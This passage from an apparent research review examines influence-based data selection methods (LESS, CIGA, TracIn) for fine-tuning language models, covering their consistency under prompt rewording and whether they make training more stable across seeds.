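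Some of the rewordings also remove content. One of the five BBH versions replaces the task description with "Answer the question below", and one HellaSwag version has no instruction, unlike the other four. The missing description did little harm, since BBH had some of the highest similarities, but the missing instruction may help explain HellaSwag's low similarities.

CIGA reduces the sensitivity by computing gradients in only one layer. For each layer $l$, Gu and colleagues measure the average length $\mu_l$ of the target examples' Adam updates and their spread $\sigma_l$ across the five wordings. They rescale both to be comparable between layers, giving $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l$, and use the layer with the highest value of

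$$\hat\mu_l-0.7\,\hat\sigma_l.$$

This picks a layer where the target examples produce large updates that change little with the wording. The chosen layer was always in the middle of the model, between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and between 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Vitel and Chhabra had also found middle layers useful for some models when removing mislabelled examples.

CIGA then combines the gradient ranking with a ranking by text-embedding similarity. A candidate in position $R_g$ of the first ranking and $R_s$ of the second scores

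$$\frac{1-\beta}{60+R_g}+\frac{\beta}{60+R_s}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, a candidate ranked 1st by gradient and 1,000th by embedding gets 0.0087, while one ranked 40th by both gets 0.0100 and so ranks higher. Gu and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each task and give the embeddings more weight when rewording changes the gradients a lot. Most of the improvement in consistency came from the choice of layer, and adding the embeddings raised the average similarity by less than 2 points.

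The comparison somewhat favours CIGA, because Gu and colleagues used the same five wordings to choose the layer and to measure consistency. New wordings would give a fairer test. LESS was more consistent than CIGA in one case, TyDiQA on Qwen3-4B.

Averaged over the five benchmarks, CIGA beat random selection by a modest 2.1 points on Llama-2-7B and 1.0 on Qwen3-4B, while LESS beat random selection by 0.7 and 0.6. CIGA's lead over LESS was statistically significant only on Llama-2-7B. CIGA took 21.4 GPU hours compared with 74.1 for LESS, mainly because it used one checkpoint instead of four.

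Gu and colleagues do not compare models fine-tuned on the five subsets selected with different wordings, so it is unclear how much harm inconsistent selection does in practice. If many subsets near the top of the ranking work equally well, as Nayak and colleagues found for the closest tenth of their pool, replacing a third of the examples may barely change the model. The inconsistency matters more to a developer who wants to explain why the method chose a particular example.

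### Do the fine-tuned models vary less?

Selection might make training steadier, because every selected example pushes the model towards the same task. The main results for LESS include standard deviations over three seeds, which allow a rough check. The numbers are in accuracy points:

| Model | MMLU, random | MMLU, LESS | TyDiQA, random | TyDiQA, LESS | BBH, random | BBH, LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
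| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Models trained on the selected subset varied more than models trained on random data in six of the nine cases, less in two and equally in one. This doesn't support the claim that selection makes training steadier, and is only weak evidence that it makes training less steady. If both kinds of data produced equally variable models, a split of six to two or wider would still happen 29% of the time.

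Three seeds give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the measured value to six times it, so for a measured 0.5 it is 0.26 to 3.1. For two standard deviations from three runs each to differ significantly at the 5% level, one must be more than 6.2 times the other. The Mistral-7B results on TyDiQA and BBH both exceed that ratio, but this may be because the random baseline varied unusually little. BBH has 920 test questions, so one question is worth 0.11 points, and a standard deviation of 0.1 means that the scores of models trained on three different random subsets differed by only a question or two. Repeating the experiment would probably give a larger standard deviation for the baseline.

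Gu and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs for ten combinations of model and benchmark. Compared with random selection, LESS varied more in four combinations, less in two and equally in four. TracIn varied more in eight and less in two, while CIGA varied more in one, less in eight and equally in one. CIGA, which selected data most consistently, also produced the most stable models, but with three runs each this is only weak evidence.

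These comparisons also mix two sources of variation. Nayak and colleagues trained three models on the same selected subset, but each of their random models on a different subset. The spread for random selection therefore includes variation from both the choice of subset and the randomness of training, while the spread for the selected subset includes only the second. The selected subset should show a smaller spread even if selection does nothing to make training more stable.

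Su and colleagues come closest to isolating the randomness of training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with three seeds on each of four selected subsets of 1,000 examples, two chosen with exact scores and two with partly recomputed ones. The standard deviation of GSM8K accuracy across seeds was between 3.0 and 5.0 points. The three models trained on one subset solved 57.7%, 66.1% and 66.6% of the test problems. They did not retrain on a fixed random subset with several seeds, so these results don't establish whether selection reduces the noise.

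Differences between pools were larger still. Models trained on random examples from the three pools scored 52.9%, 28.2% and 35.5%, and models trained on the exact-score subsets, with the balanced rule, scored 66.1%, 45.3% and 54.4%. The two sets of scores rose and fell together, and the selected subsets led by 13 to 19 points. Comparing methods on the same pool therefore gives a much more reliable estimate of the gain than comparing averages from different pools.

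Results also vary between research groups. With Llama-2-7B, Xia and colleagues found that LESS beat random selection on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH. Gu and colleagues found that LESS beat random selection by 5.1 points on TyDiQA but trailed it by 0.3 on MMLU and 1.9 on BBH. They used a somewhat different data pool and trained for one epoch instead of four. Changes of this kind moved the measured gain by several times the standard deviation between seeds.

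Steady training can also mean that the loss falls quickly and smoothly. Yuan and colleagues report that Llama-2-13B reached a lower training loss sooner on the 10% of the data chosen by their method than on the 10% chosen by Superfiltering. But each curve measures the loss on a different subset, so the lower one may reflect easier examples. In Su and colleagues' experiments, plain top-$K$ selection produced the lowest training loss of all the methods but also the lowest test accuracy.

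No study appears to have directly tested whether influence-based selection makes fine-tuning more stable. A direct test would compare models retrained with many seeds on one fixed selected subset and one fixed random subset. Detecting a doubling of the standard deviation would require about 20 runs on each subset. With the settings of Xia and colleagues, those 40 runs on 5% subsets would take 16,960 training steps, about as many as two runs on the full pool.
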